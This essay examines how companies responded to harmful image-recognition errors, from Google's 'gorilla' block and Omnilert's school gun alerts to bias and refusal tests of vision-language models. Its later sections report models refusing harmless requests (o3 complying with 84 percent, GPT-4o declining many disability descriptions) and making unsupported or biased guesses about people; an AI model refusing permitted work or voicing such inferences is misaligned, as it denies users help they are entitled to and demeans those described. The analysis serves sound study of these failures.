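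Twitter's researchers considered several repairs to its photo cropping. Twitter could have chosen the crop point at random, with each point's probability proportional to its score, but then the same photo would get different crops. It could have averaged the highest-scoring points, but if those points were on two people, the average might fall on an empty patch of wall between them. It could also have offered users a few points to choose from, or asked them to confirm the crop when high scores were spread across the picture, much as a classifier can abstain when it is unsure.

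Twitter instead stopped using the model to crop photos of standard shape. It promised on 1 October 2020 to rely on the model less, began testing full-size photos in March 2021, and released them to everyone in May. The company concluded that how to crop a picture is "a decision best made by people".

Yee and colleagues argue that this reason would hold even if the split were exactly even, because the meaning of a crop depends on the picture. Being the face in the preview is flattering if the post is about software engineers and damaging if it is about criminals. They also checked the complaint that the software focused on women's bodies. In about 3 of 100 photos of each sex, it centred on something other than the head, usually a jersey number or a badge. Cutting a woman's head out of the preview can still harm her, even when the cause is innocent.

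### Facebook and the word "primates"

In 2021 Facebook asked people who had watched a video of Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about primates. The video, posted by the Daily Mail on 27 June 2020, showed the men in confrontations with white civilians and police officers. WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) reports that Facebook apologised on 3 September, called the prompt an unacceptable error and disabled the whole topic recommendation feature.

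The video had been online for more than a year, but the prompt may have appeared only towards the end of that time. Engadget's *Facebook AI mislabels video of Black men as 'Primates' content* says the people who saw the prompt had watched the video recently. Facebook said it was still looking for the cause when it turned the feature off, so it can't have based its choice of remedy on a diagnosis.

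### Microsoft retires the emotion detector

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its face-analysis service would stop inferring people's emotions, gender and age, and stop detecting smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. No single embarrassing incident prompted the change. Microsoft closed these functions to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

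Microsoft (2022) explained that experts don't agree on what an emotion is, and that the link between expression and feeling may not hold across regions, groups and uses. It also mentioned privacy, and the risk that customers would use the results to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. A shortage of data could partly explain the problem of generalising across regions. But collecting more faces wouldn't fix the lack of a definition, because annotators who disagree about what "angry" means can't supply correct labels.

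Gender classification is a more informative case, because Microsoft had already removed most of its classifier's errors on darker-skinned women after *Gender Shades* and still withdrew the function four years later.

Microsoft kept the technology for Seeing AI, its app for blind people. A blind user may badly want to know whether the person opposite is smiling, while a shop that scans its customers has a much weaker claim to the same information. The company was in effect weighing the harm of the same label differently in different products.

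Alongside the withdrawal, Microsoft began collecting data to reduce gaps between groups and advised customers to have people review the results. It also reported that some errors that had looked like unfairness came from dark or blurry pictures, and conceded that such pictures can be more common for some groups. It offered a tool that flags poor lighting or blur so that an app can ask for a better photo. The tool does not change the model or how harmful its errors are, and it suits a face scan at login, where the user can take another photo, better than an old concert photo.

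Microsoft has also responded to a harm mainly with data. A March 2020 study found that speech-to-text systems across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft hired a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied speech. It could hardly have fixed the problem by blocking a label, because a transcription service that leaves out words it is likely to get wrong is of little use to the people it already serves badly.

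### Five kinds of remedy

The remedies differ in what they change, and also in what outsiders could learn about the cause if a remedy worked.

| Remedy | Examples | What it changes | What success would suggest about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a label | Flickr's "ape", Google Photos' "gorilla" | Whether the label can appear | Nothing, because the label disappears whatever the cause |
| Raise a threshold | Cloud Vision's "gun" | How high a score the label needs | The wrong labels had lower scores than many correct ones |
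| Withdraw a feature | Twitter's crop, Facebook's prompt, Microsoft's emotion detector | Whether the system decides at all | Nothing |
| Retrain on new data | The vendors in *Gender Shades* | What the model learns | The old data were at fault, if nothing else changed |
| Add human review | Microsoft's advice to customers, Flickr's deleted tags | Who makes or corrects the final decision | People can recognise the mistake |

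Of these, only the raised threshold and the retraining can reveal much about the cause, and only with measurements that companies seldom publish. If Google had shown that its new threshold removed "gun" from nearly all the thermometers and kept it on nearly all the guns, that would suggest that weighting the errors differently could have prevented most of the harm. If many guns had also lost the label, that would suggest that the model's scores barely separated guns from thermometers.

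Human reviewers who see only a system's low-confidence labels will miss its high-confidence mistakes. Review also takes time, so it is more practical for a police investigation than for a photo library with billions of pictures.

### What each account recommends

A company that attributes the harm to the data would ask different people for help, and stop work at a different point, than one that attributes it to the classifier's objective.

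| | Data account | Objective account |
|---|---|---|
| Main repair | Collect more varied photos, correct the labels and captions, then retrain | Set a cost for each kind of error, then raise thresholds, abstain or block |
| Who carries it out | Data collectors, annotators and the engineers who train the model | Product managers and the engineers who set decision rules, with advice from the people the errors harm |
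| Measure of success | Error rates are low and similar for every group | The total harm from errors falls, even if accuracy falls too |
| What it misses | Rare errors that still insult people, and labels that do harm when correct | Confident mistakes, and groups whose photos lose their useful labels |

A company can prevent a harm without making its classifier more accurate, or the reverse. Google's block on "gorilla" prevents the insult but doesn't make the app any better at recognising Black people. Microsoft made its gender classifier more accurate, but customers could still use it to sort strangers by gender.

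The two measures can also conflict during a repair. If a company raises the threshold for every label that could insult a person, the harm falls immediately, but users also report fewer errors. Engineers rely partly on those reports to decide which photos to collect. A company that wants to make both repairs should therefore keep recording the hidden scores after it stops showing the label.

### From the remedy back to the cause

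The pattern seems at first to favour the objective account. Flickr blocked a label within about two weeks, Google raised a threshold within days, and Facebook had switched its feature off by the time the news broke. Google had removed the "gorilla" label from Google Photos within about a day. These remedies made the errors less likely or impossible, and none needed new training photos.

But companies would probably have done the same if the data had been at fault. Collecting photos and retraining takes months, while an engineer can block a word in an afternoon, and a company facing bad headlines wants the insult gone that day. According to The New York Times, companies in the industry commonly wall off faulty features instead of fixing them. The fact that blocking a word works doesn't show what caused the insult, and how quickly a company does it shows even less.

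A company's choice of a quick remedy is weak evidence of what caused the harm. Suppose companies choose a quick remedy 90 percent of the time when badly set error penalties caused the harm, and 80 percent of the time when poor data did. Someone who initially thought the two causes equally likely would, after seeing a quick remedy, put the chance of badly set penalties at 53 percent. These rates are guesses, but the result stays close to 50 percent as long as companies usually choose the quick remedy in both situations.

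Google Photos is the best check on the inference, because Google blocked a label even though two of its former employees blamed the training data. Google also told the New York Times that it had since improved its technology by "diversifying our image datasets", but it kept the block. Someone who looked only at the missing label would have overlooked the work on the data.

Such retraining is easy to overlook because companies seldom announce it, whereas users notice a blocked search term as soon as they try it. Barlas and colleagues tested five image taggers on the same portraits twice, three years apart, and all five used a different set of tags the second time. Amazon's service had gained 24 tags and lost 10, while the service from Clarifai, a smaller company, had gained 12 and lost 30. Only Google had announced a specific change. Barlas and colleagues caution that repeating a test can't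 show why a service changed.

Larger surveys of AI incidents have the same limitation. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, used a language model to classify the responses to 1,060 incidents, from car crashes to deepfakes. The company or user responsible made a public statement in 51 percent of cases. Content removals and product recalls followed 11 percent of incidents, changes to the system's design another 11 percent, and permanent withdrawals 4 percent. So quick removals don't clearly outnumber deeper repairs. But "design changes" include new safeguards as well as retraining. One such change was LinkedIn's use of more varied names to reduce gender bias in a name-prediction tool. Xiao and colleagues also warn that they may have missed changes companies kept private.

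Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found a formal response on record for only 48 of 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. That 5 percent is far below the 51 percent in the other survey, partly because Richards and colleagues relied on the database's tags for official responses, which its editors began adding only in 2023. They agree with earlier critics that the news reports in the database usually contain too little technical detail to explain a failure.

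The choice of a quick remedy is therefore almost no evidence of what caused a particular wrong label, but it is better evidence of what companies want. When Google accepted that Cloud Vision would miss more real guns, it showed that it considered a false "gun" label worse than a missed gun, at least once the public was watching. If the old threshold didn't reflect that preference, the system was misaligned in the broad sense, whatever had produced the bad scores. However, Google may have formed the preference only after the complaint, and it may have been trying to protect its reputation.

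Facebook can't so easily claim it didn't know how much harm this error does. Its prompt, which attached "primates" to a video of people, appeared six years after Google's apology had made the comparison of Black people with apes the best-known mistake in image recognition. Facebook has never said whether it had a safeguard that failed. If it had none, the lack of one is stronger evidence for the objective account than its decision to switch the feature off.

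## Who decides what each kind of error costs?

Google could block the word "gorilla" with little inconvenience to users because few people need to find gorillas among their photos. A school's gun detector would be useless if it couldn't report guns, so its developer has to weigh false alarms against misses. After a false alarm, police may point their guns at a child, and if the detector misses a gun, a child may be shot. Ruling out false alarms entirely would mean never raising an alarm, and ruling out misses would mean having police at the school all day.

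Gun Detect, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, has been involved in both a missed detection and a false alarm. In January 2025 it raised no alarm before a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate. In October 2025 it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old Black student in Baltimore County, Maryland, who was holding a bag of chips, and police handcuffed him at gunpoint. The harm in these cases is mainly physical and legal, not representational. But it is easier to examine how serious an error is here than with an insulting label, because nobody can dismiss either error.

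### A cancelled alert

According to Omnilert's *AI Gun Detection Technology*, the software first finds a human body in the video "without regard to color, gender, or other personal attributes". It then looks for a firearm close to the body and tracks both across frames to determine whether the person is brandishing a gun. Alerts above a set threshold go to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who decide whether to forward them to the school. Omnilert accepts that computers make mistakes and says a human always verifies a detection.

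At Kenwood High School, the first human check failed. The students say in their lawsuit that the software gave a 90 percent probability of a gun (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). A company spokesman told Griffin (2025) that the monitoring staff forwarded the image because it "closely resembled a gun being held". Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips.

The second check worked. Omnilert sent the alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 the district's safety staff and a police representative had reviewed it, found no threat and cancelled it. But the principal had also received the alert and didn't know it had been cancelled. At 7:17 she reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. According to the district's timeline in The Baltimore Banner, police arrived at 7:23 after receiving a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

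Investigators for Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the position and angle of Allen's hand, along with reflections from the object, had triggered the alert. They also found that zooming in on the image on a phone could hide the message cancelling the alert. According to The Baltimore Banner, they concluded that the system "did not show any bias" because it analyzes objects and doesn't factor in race or gender.

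That reason is weak, because a program that never receives anyone's race can still make more mistakes about objects in dark hands, as the Cloud Vision thermometer test suggested. But there is no evidence that Omnilert's software does so. Testers could check this by filming people with different skin tones holding the same phone, umbrella and bag of chips in the same light. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still suspects bias. He also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white, which no test of the software could answer.

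The investigators reported that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. Together, these figures imply fewer than 4 police calls for every 10,000 flags, which shows how much the system relies on people. The lawsuit calls more than 99 percent of alerts false positives, but Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Even so, if many flags score around 90 percent, those scores can't be read as the chance that somebody has a real gun.

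### What the camera could see at Antioch

Nashville's school district and Omnilert gave different explanations for the missed gun. A district spokesman said the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read", according to a lawsuit described by NewsChannel 5. Omnilert told WPLN News that the gun was never in view. The district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria that pointed at a different part of the room. That camera later detected the guns of responding police officers.

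If the gun was in view but too small to recognise, the software may have given it a low score, and a lower threshold might have produced an alarm. If it was out of view, neither a lower threshold nor a better classifier would have helped, and the school would have needed more cameras or another way of finding weapons, such as a metal detector. Omnilert's account is more detailed, and the later alerts suggest that the software was running properly, but the company has an interest in blaming the placement of the cameras.

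Antioch is therefore an uncertain example of a threshold set too high. It does show that a district makes choices about missed guns before anyone sets a threshold, such as how many cameras will run the software. The district has since added the software to more cameras and installed a second detection system from another company.

### One victim for another

If a false alarm is one hundredth as bad as a missed gun, weighing the two harms justifies an alarm whenever the chance of a gun is above about 1 percent. At that threshold, the district accepts about 100 false alarms for each real gun. Raising the threshold spares some students a false alarm but leaves others exposed to a gun that the system would have reported.

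Suppose the detector gives every object a score. The scores of harmless objects follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of visible guns follow one centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap because some phones and guns look alike. An improved detector raises the guns' average score to 4.

| Detector | Raises an alarm above | False alarms per 100,000 harmless objects | Guns missed out of 100 |
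|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 15,866 | 16 |
| Original | 2 | 2,275 | 50 |
| Original | 3 | 135 | 84 |
| Improved | 3 | 135 | 16 |

If 100,000 harmless objects and 100 guns pass the cameras, raising the original detector's threshold from 2 to 3 prevents 2,140 false alarms but misses 34 more guns. That is worth doing only if a missed gun is less than about 63 times as bad as a false alarm. Changing the original detector's threshold can't reduce both kinds of error, but the improved detector does because it separates guns from harmless objects better.

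The harm from a missed gun is also easy to overstate, because it includes only the part of a shooting that an alarm would have prevented. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told CNN that the technology usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of detecting a weapon. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that shooters usually keep a gun hidden until just before they use it, which leaves almost no time to intervene. Musa also reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that Marlow and Marc Zimmerman, who studies the prevention of gun injuries, knew of no data proving that such software prevents school shootings.

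Marlow's objection changes the calculation. Suppose a shooting costs 1,000,000 and a false alarm costs 100. If an alarm always prevented the shooting, police should come when the chance of a gun is above 0.01 percent. If it prevented only one shooting in a hundred, a miss would cost 10,000, and the threshold would rise to about 1 percent.

The harm from a false alarm isn't fixed either. If a trained person glances at a picture and dismisses it, the mistake wastes only a few seconds. The software can therefore use a low threshold for sending a picture to a person, while the district requires much stronger evidence before it calls the police. At Kenwood, human review had already caught the mistake, but the staff's communications then made it dangerous.

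Charles County, also in Maryland, sends the alerts only to its security team. Its head of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told Griffin that principals "are not security experts" and that his district had had no false positives. He presumably meant none that led to a police response, since he also described alerts about toy weapons. His district is much smaller than Baltimore County's, so its record doesn't prove that the procedure is safer, but the procedure does prevent cancelled alerts from misleading principals.

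Baltimore County retrained its staff after the incident. Retraining doesn't change the detector's error rate, but it could make each false alarm less harmful. A district where false alarms did less harm could justify a lower detection threshold, and so miss fewer guns.

### Can scientists leave the costs to somebody else?

Richard Rudner addressed a version of this problem in philosophy of science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For ethical reasons, the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner concluded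 that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Rudner's argument applies closely to classifiers. "This is a gun" is a hypothesis about a picture, and the threshold is the point at which the system accepts it. We cannot work out from any picture where that threshold should be.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. He also thought a scientist couldn't set the right standard of evidence, because people use the same hypothesis in many decisions, and a mistake is more serious in some than in others.

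Jeffrey's division of labour resembles Elkan's recommendation for classifiers and Russell's distinction between perceiving and deciding. Some vendors already leave part of the decision to the customer. Linker Vision's *Detection Settings*, a manual for another company's video software, explains how users can set a different threshold for each type of object.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, so the same problem arises one step later. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in a hypothesis isn't the same as accepting a second hypothesis about it. For a single score from a neural network, Jeffrey seems to be right, since the network calculates the number and nobody has to accept anything. But someone at the company still has to decide that the scores are reliable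 enough to give to customers. Testing them on rare events takes many pictures, and when the developers stop testing, they have judged the remaining risk of error tolerable.

Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) to choices that scientists make well before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, from research on the toxic chemical dioxin, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and reported different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and calling them all cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than calling them all harmless. Any probability later calculated from the counts depends on that choice.

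The pathologists were doing much the same job as the annotators who label a classifier's training pictures. Suppose an annotator must mark a blurred frame of a student holding something dark as "gun" or "no gun". If the instructions say to mark doubtful objects as guns, the trained model will give higher scores to doubtful objects in every school that uses it. A customer who later sets the threshold carefully won't know that the labels already favor false alarms over missed guns.

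A follower of Jeffrey could ask ten annotators and record that three saw a gun, which keeps the uncertainty in the data. That would be an improvement, but someone would still have to make other choices, such as whether to spend the budget on more pictures of partly hidden handguns, which would mostly reduce misses, or of phones and snack bags, which would mostly reduce false alarms. Koray Karaca applied the argument to machine learning in *Values and Inductive Risk in Machine Learning Modelling* (2021), arguing that developers of two-label classifiers make value judgements when they decide how to balance false positives against false negatives.

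So engineers who follow Jeffrey's advice make fewer value judgements on behalf of strangers, but they still make some. The advice also works only if the probability reaches the person who acts. At Kenwood, the software's 90 percent was already a poor guide to the chance of a real gun. The message that reached the police reported a person with a weapon and left out both the number and the cancellation.

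### Costs that the customer doesn't pay

After the Kenwood incident, Omnilert and the school district both said the technology had worked as intended. That is fair if it was intended to forward anything that resembled a gun and let people decide, and it would mean the detector wasn't misaligned by the company's own standard. Allen would presumably use a different standard, but like the woman in the concert photo, he had no say in what the system was for.

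School districts are Omnilert's customers. Baltimore County has a three-year, $2.6 million contract and budgets about $5.09 per student each year for the monitoring service. A false alarm typically takes up some of the district's staff time, but it can also lead to a student being handcuffed. Suppose a missed gun does 10,000 units of harm and a false alarm that reaches the police does 100, of which 1 falls on the district and 99 on the student. A district that counted only its own share of the false alarm would call the police at a 0.01 percent chance of a gun. If it also counted the student's share, it would wait for a chance of about 1 percent.

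Missed guns and false alarms both harm students, so this is not simply a conflict between a company and outsiders. Max Schachter lost his son Alex in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and has more reason than most people to fear a missed gun. Yet in an essay for Safe Schools for Alex, he writes that false alarms also have a cost "paid by children". He urges districts to ask vendors in writing for the false positive rate in a real school and the conditions in which detection fails.

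Lawsuits are one way to make companies and districts pay for harm to other people. Antonyous Henin, a student wounded at Antioch, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026. He alleges product liability and misleading marketing, and he accuses the installer of negligence. Omnilert had not yet answered in court when WPLN News reported on the case, and in November Matthews wrote that no court had established the allegations. According to Nashville Scene, the parents of Josselin Corea Escalante, the student who died, are separately suing the school district and the local government.

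In Baltimore County, Allen and three other students whom police detained with him sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully and that Omnilert was negligent. These claims are also untested. The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using the system until they adopt adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff, according to *Omnilert* by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them.

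The two suits against Omnilert seek damages for opposite errors, Henin's for a missed gun and the Baltimore County students' for a false alarm. If only Henin could win damages, the company would have a reason to lower its threshold, and it would have a reason to raise it if only the students could. Because it faces both suits, it gains most from a detector that recognises guns better. The students' proposed order would require the county to make false alarms less dangerous, but it wouldn't require a different threshold.

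A company can also cut its legal costs without making anyone safer. Henin's complaint alleges that after the shooting, Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning about false alerts. Unless schools read the warning and add their own checks, it gives the company a better defence but leaves students at the same risk. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) notes that Omnilert could be liable for failing to disclose the system's limits even if the software worked as designed. It adds that courts generally don't admit later improvements as proof of liability, because doing so could discourage companies from making them.

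Courts also act years after somebody has chosen the threshold. In *A Doritos Bag, a Police Response, and an AI Accountability Crisis*, Stewart (2025) wants independent tests and bias audits before schools or police use such systems, and wants to extend responsibility to the developers and the institutions that buy the systems. The students' lawyers want districts to involve families, students and teachers in deciding whether and how to use detectors, and to publish errors and outcomes.

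Asking those people is the right way to start, but someone would still have to combine their answers. Suppose 90 percent of families put the cost of a false alarm at 10, and the other 10 percent, whose children have more to fear from an encounter with armed police, put it at 1,000. If the cost of a missed gun is 10,000, the median answer gives a threshold of 0.1 percent and the average gives about 1.1 percent. If the district uses the median, the higher cost reported by the families most afraid of a false alarm has no effect on the threshold.

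## Do general-purpose models change the answer?

A school district can set a threshold for "gun" because its detector gives that label a score. Many people now ask about their photos using a *vision-language model*, which takes in pictures and text and answers in sentences. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Ask Photos all run on such models. These models have no fixed label set, so a company can't prevent an insult by deleting a label.

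*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a picture of someone working at a desk. A model asked to describe the picture mentions the tidy office, a lamp and some framed pictures. When it is told that the person may have a mental health disorder, the model describes someone "seemingly withdrawn and tense" and takes the dim lighting as a possible sign of emotional strain. These words are not insults, and blocking "tense" would spoil many accurate descriptions. Engelmann and Susser point out that worries about stereotypes and demeaning labels now extend to anything a model can write about any group.

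### From web captions to written rules

Developers build these models in stages, starting with *pretraining*, in which the model learns from huge numbers of pictures and texts, many of them from the web. The model divides each picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and processes these in the same layers as words. The usual loss, cross-entropy on the next word, treats an insulting wrong word like any other wrong word. The model also learns associations from captions, such as the one between Black people and crime in LAION-400M.

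In *post-training*, people, or another model that applies written rules, compare two whole answers to the same question or score each one. Training then makes the higher-rated answer more likely. Finally, the company adds standing instructions and separate filters that can stop a request or an answer.

Post-training can teach a model that some mistakes are worse than others without anyone specifying a cost matrix. A rater who prefers "the picture is too dark to tell" to "a gorilla" has judged intuitively which mistake would be worse. The rater only has to recognise the insult on seeing it, which is much easier than listing in advance every harmful confusion among 1,000 labels.

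But a comparison records which answer is better and leaves out by how much. A common method gives each answer a score, s, and assumes that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Among 100 of the blurred photos from the worked example, 80 show gorillas and 20 show people. If the raters know what each photo shows and reward correct answers, they prefer "gorilla" to "too blurred to tell" for 80 photos and the reverse for 20. The score for "gorilla" is then higher by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4, so training favours the insulting label, as the equal-cost rule did.

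Raters who know the history of the insult and judge only by what they can see in the picture will prefer the vague answer all 100 times. Numerical scores would also work. With the penalties in the worked example, "gorilla" would average −200 points and the vague answer −0.1. Preference training can therefore penalize some errors more than others, but only if the instructions to raters or the scoring scheme include that difference.

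The raters may have little say in this. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that project managers and clients often decide which values the raters' judgements should reflect. Members of a group may also disagree about whether a description misrepresents them, and Engelmann and Susser argue that it is unclear who has the authority to settle such disputes.

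OpenAI sets out many of its decisions in the Model Spec, a public set of rules that *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override a root rule, so it works like an unlimited penalty. Even a hint can override a guideline. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate cancels the guideline against swearing.

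The ranking determines which instruction takes priority, but not how bad each mistake is. OpenAI addresses that partly through examples. In one, a model watching live video of someone cooking should stay silent when the cook walks away from a lit stove, but speak up when dark smoke rises from the pan. OpenAI marks both warning at the first point and staying silent once there is smoke as violations, which places the threshold for speaking up between the two without giving a number. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the rules.

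Like a cost matrix, a rule about describing people won't help if the model is certain that it sees a gorilla.

### "Who is more dangerous?"

Companies publish some of their safety tests in *system cards*, reports that accompany a new model. In its 2023 card for GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, OpenAI defined an *ungrounded inference* as one that the information in the picture or text doesn't justify. It also reported that the model refused more than 98 percent of requests to identify people, and that training had reduced its accuracy at naming them to 0 percent. OpenAI lowered the accuracy on purpose, which makes sense only if a correct name can do harm.

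For ungrounded inferences, OpenAI reported how often the model used the right refusal style, meaning a brief refusal. This rate rose from 7.5 to 50 percent, but it doesn't measure how often the model refused overall.

OpenAI (2025) published more useful figures that April in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models it has since retired. It had trained both to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences about a person in a photo, such as "who is more dangerous?" or "what job does she have?" An automatic test measured how often they refused, and an adversarial version used requests designed to get around the training.

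| Request | o1 (an earlier model) | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a person | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Identify a person, adversarial | 77% | 95% | 88% |
| Make an ungrounded inference | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Make an ungrounded inference, adversarial | 82% | 92% | 81% |

OpenAI gives these rates without the number of questions or a breakdown by race or gender, so a high overall rate could hide frequent failures for one group. The tests also begin with someone asking for the inference, whereas Alciné never asked Google Photos to describe his friend. A refusal rate gives little information about the inferences a model includes in its output without being asked.

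The image tests in the vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover a different risk, because each starts with a request that breaks OpenAI's rules. They don't cover a user who innocently asks for a description of a holiday photo and gets a demeaning one. OpenAI took the tests from its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), where they had six categories: hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse and carry out tasks, gave safe answers in 97.9 to 99.5 percent of cases, depending on the category. GPT-6 Astra generally improved on its immediate predecessor.

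The agent's card does include a test closer to inferences about people. The agent refused 98.5 percent of tasks that invaded somebody's privacy, which under OpenAI's policy include going online to infer sensitive personal facts. In all ten manual tests, it also refused to make decisions about matters such as housing, jobs or credit from highly sensitive data. However, those decisions would cause allocative harm.

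Models also refuse requests they should answer. In a separate test of harmless requests, o3 complied with only 84 percent and o4-mini with 81 percent. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions that give enough information for an answer. When ChatGPT agent got those questions wrong, it was mostly because it mistakenly refused to answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models and is also more helpful on legitimate ones. A stricter refusal rule alone couldn't improve both, just as moving the gun detector's threshold couldn't reduce both kinds of error.

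### Describing disabled people

Panda and colleagues tested what models add to a description when told that the person may have a disability. They used 200 realistic synthetic pictures of people at work or in everyday activities, and 15 models, including some from Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI. For each picture, they asked each model for a plain description and then for nine more, each time telling it to consider that the person may have a certain kind of disability. This gave 1,800 pairs of descriptions per model. They then used another language model, whose judgements largely agreed with those of annotators with experience of disability, to identify guesses that appeared only when the prompt mentioned a disability.

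| Model | Unsupported guesses | Declined to describe, fully or partly | Unsupported guesses after a corrective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 2.7% | 41.7% | 0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Google's Gemma 3 4B (open weights) | 94.3% | 0.2% | 31.9% |

Open stereotypes were much rarer, at 4.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.2 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and zero for GPT-4o. Testing only for slurs and stereotypes would have missed most of the problem.

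GPT-4o guessed least but answered fully in only 58 percent of cases. Even if all its guesses came from those cases, it guessed in only about 5 percent of them, so declining explains only part of its advantage. Someone who mentions a friend's disability would still get a poor answer about four times in ten, which is a form of erasure. Across all the models, refusals were concentrated on developmental and mental health conditions, and mentioning blindness or deafness did not increase them.

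The wording of the prompt probably raised the rates, because a model told to consider that somebody may have a disorder could reasonably treat this as a request to look for signs of it. The judge also received only the two texts, not the picture. Unexpectedly, white men drew the most speculation and Black women the least.

Panda and colleagues suspect that the models rely too much on stories about disability learned from text, and that their vision is not the main problem, but they did not test this. Gemini could describe the same pictures factually when given the corrective instruction, which supports part of the idea. But the added emotional detail could come from pretraining, where stories about disability often dwell on struggle, or from post-training, if raters rewarded long and sympathetic answers. Nobody has run the test on the same models before and after post-training, so the fault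 can't yet be assigned to either stage.

Further training did reduce it. Panda and colleagues trained two small open models with *direct preference optimisation*, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Whenever the judge flagged the description written with a disability in mind, they marked the neutral description as the better one. The training pictures came from a set of 1,045 photos, each showing one person. After training, both models stopped producing stereotypes and pitying descriptions in the test, and they made fewer unsupported guesses than with the instruction alone. This repair used new data as well as a new objective, since each pair of descriptions is a training example.

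### Hairdressers seen from behind

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (May 2026), Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji come closer to locating a fault. For each of 15 occupations, they generated pictures, usually 60, of people whose gender a viewer couldn't determine. They showed these to four open models that had already been post-trained.

When asked what the person was doing, three of the four models almost always avoided mentioning gender. When asked to guess "male" or "female", the models mostly answered "male", even for jobs that women usually do. Women make up 92 percent of American hairdressers, but the models labeled 88 to 97 percent of the hairdressers male. For babysitters, who are 93 percent women, the range was 72 to 97 percent. Makeup artists were the only group that all four models labeled mostly female.

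If the models had applied the equal-cost rule to the real workforce, they would have predicted "female" for every hairdresser. Their training pictures may have had a different gender balance, particularly for figures without visible faces, but Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that frequency alone explains such a consistent lean toward "male". They compare it to the human habit of assuming that an unspecified person is a man.

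They then looked inside the models. For each patch of a picture, at each layer, they found the 20 words most similar to the patch from a balanced list of male and female terms, such as "father" and "wife". If 14 of the 20 were female, the patch scored (14 − 6) / 20, or 0.4 towards female. They scored the whole picture by averaging the 5 percent of patches with the strongest lean.

For firefighters and construction workers, the male lean lasted through all the layers. For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, the middle layers leaned female, but the lean collapsed near the output and sometimes became male. No occupation showed the opposite pattern. Adding a "female" direction to the middle layers could flip an answer from male to female, while adding a random direction of the same size did not, so the internal signal appears to influence the answer.

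To find out when the pattern arose, Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated the measurement on a version of one of the models, Qwen2-VL-7B, that had not been post-trained. The female lean already collapsed in the late layers, though less sharply than in the post-trained version. They conclude that pretraining created the pattern and post-training strengthened it.

This is the best available evidence on the question, but it concerns a single model. The researchers checked the synthetic pictures against real photos only for construction workers and nurses. The female lean for nurses persisted through the last layer, so the check doesn't cover the surprising cases, such as hairdressers.

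### Masked or removed?

Post-training could remove a learned association, such as one between Black men and crime. It could also mask the association, leaving it inside the model but teaching the model not to put it into words.

Pressing a model for an answer doesn't reveal whether a prejudice has been removed or only masked. In the adversarial test, o4-mini failed to refuse 19 percent of requests for ungrounded inferences, so its training hadn't made such answers impossible. But an unprejudiced model would also guess if somebody talked it into answering. A forced choice between "male" and "female" has the same weakness. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests on GPT-6 Astra without the outer filters, which shows whether the model behaves well on its own, but not whether a prejudice inside the model has been masked or removed.

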